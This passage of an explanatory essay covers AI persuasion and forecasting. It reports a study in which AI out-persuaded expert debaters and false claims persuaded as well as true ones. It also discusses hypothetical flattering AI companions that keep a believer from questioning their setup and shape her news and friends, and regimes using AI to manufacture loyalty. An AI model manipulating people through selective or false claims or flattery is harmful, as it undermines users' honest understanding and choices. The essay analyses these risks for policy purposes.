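An advisor can give an honest probability and still influence people through everything else it says. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong that influence can be. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

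The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to world champion debaters. The best could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AIs moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
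| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Alexander's post quotes Kapoor and Narayanan predicting that AI wouldn't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This result counts somewhat against that prediction, although giving away a few pence is a very small sacrifice.

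The AIs seem to have won by giving more information. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AIs lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made them write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Unrestricted AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made 12.

False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

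Five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. But a temporary change of opinion can decide a vote held the next day, and an advisor can repeat the conversation. The participants were paid to talk to strangers, so the AIs might do worse against a friend or a trusted doctor.

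The researchers told these AIs to persuade, whereas people would ask an AI advisor to inform them. But the researchers did this by giving written instructions to commercial models, so an advisor's owner could probably do the same without retraining it. Before the vote on the flood barrier, the advisor could give every resident an honest forecast of a 20% chance of a flood, then tell them dozens of true stories, either about drowned families or about barriers that failed. The choice of stories could change the result of the vote even though the forecast stayed the same.

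Keeping an advisor's messages short might limit its persuasiveness to that of a skilled human, but people would also learn less from it. The town could instead have the advisor send everyone the same text, with the forecast first and then the best few reasons on each side. A slanted selection of reasons would be easier to spot there than in thousands of private conversations.

### Advisors that tell people what they want to hear

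Sometimes users themselves want the bias. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames flattery by today's assistants partly on training them to please. A company that hopes to keep its customers may have little reason to stop the flattery.

Shulman worries that people will choose a flattering AI if they have an excuse to think it honest. For example, someone certain that her religion is true could notice that honest AIs tend to weaken people's faith, and ask for one that helps her keep hers. That AI might reason normally about whether a tap will leak but differently about anything related to her religion. Shulman thinks one of its first steps would be to get her to stop thinking about how it had been set up. If it were also her constant companion, it could influence which news she read and which friends she saw.

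Such an advisor could have an excellent forecasting record, just as ChatGPT could while favouring OpenAI, because only a few of its answers would be wrong. The believer would also not want to check those answers.

Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought most people would find it creepy to shut themselves off from other views. He worried less about scattered groups of believers than about a government that imposed such advisors on everyone. Shulman gave the example of a ruling party that promotes officials according to a loyalty score and uses AI to raise officials' scores. Making officials really believe the party line might turn out to raise their scores the most. A party that used AI this way might never produce a leader like Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to lead the Soviet Union while thinking that much of its system was terrible.

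Rulers could also deceive themselves. If Iran's clerics saw that some AIs weakened faith and others strengthened it, they might require everyone, including themselves, to use the ones that strengthened it. Each cleric would then have a reason to seem more devout than the others, and their successors might base decisions on beliefs that no honest advisor could correct.

Shulman admits that little may help when a regime is determined to do this. Research on how it happens might at least serve as a warning to leaders who don't want to delude themselves. Companies could refuse to supply North Korea with models for propaganda, but this wouldn't work if North Korea could download equally good models for free.

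### Who buys forecasts now

Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts. Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its industry might change.

Ordinary people can buy some forecasts too. Alexander's forecast about colds cost $8, and in July 2026 FutureSearch gave new users $20 of free credit. FutureSearch was the only specialised system that he knew of that was open to the public, as Preseen had a waiting list. People can otherwise use ordinary chatbots, which are several months behind the specialised systems.

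A small delay like that hardly matters to a town deciding whether to build a flood barrier, and the town loses nothing if its neighbours have a slightly better forecast. A published flood forecast is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it.

A secret forecast can be an advantage over other people, like the harvest news in Hirshleifer's example. Suppose a farmer's field will be worth $1 million if a railway station opens nearby and $200,000 if it doesn't. She thinks the station has a 10% chance, so she values the field at $280,000. A developer's AI gives the station a 60% chance, which makes the field worth $680,000. If he buys it for $300,000, he expects to gain $380,000, which she would have kept if she had seen the same forecast. (These numbers are invented.)

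Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets, leaving little profit for people who can't afford the best tools. Better AI could give a similar advantage in politics. A company that opposes a new rule could use its best system to forecast which concession would win over each legislator, while the legislators relied on a cheap chatbot to forecast the rule's effects.

Developers have the same worry about countries. Veselovsky thinks AI forecasting can do good but told the newspaper that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. A government that could better predict how a rival would respond to threats could gain more by making them. Each government therefore has a reason to keep its best forecasting system secret, even if both would benefit from sharing one.

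### What public provision could fix

A government could pay for forecasts and publish them, as Britain already does for its budget. At $8 each, 100,000 forecasts would cost $800,000, plus the cost of checking the questions and answers. Towns, charities and small businesses could then use forecasts that were good enough for most of their decisions. The farmer could look up the chance of a new station before selling.

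Public provision wouldn't help much where the advantage comes from having a better forecast than somebody else, since the developer could still pay for a better one. But publishing a forecast could reduce his advantage. If the public forecast gave the station a 50% chance, the farmer would ask for at least $600,000, and the developer could expect to gain no more than $80,000.

It also wouldn't give rival countries a forecaster they both trusted. According to Wiblin, Bengio wants a coalition of countries to develop advanced AI together, share the benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. He thinks any single company or government would be too likely to abuse the power. A coalition would be harder for one member to capture, but countries outside it would have to decide whether to believe its promises.

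Equal access doesn't remove the supplier's power either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a campaign had the same persuasive AI, its maker could decide which positions it would argue for. A government that ran a public forecaster would have similar power. A minister might not want it to forecast before an election that her main policy would probably fail.

One safeguard is to share control among people who distrust each other. Shulman mentions that America's election regulator must include members of both main parties, because neither would trust a regulator chosen by the other. A public forecaster could have a similar board, with the power to choose its questions, inspect its data and publish its answers without a minister's permission. The parties might then block each other's questions, so a minority of the board should be enough to approve publishing a forecast.
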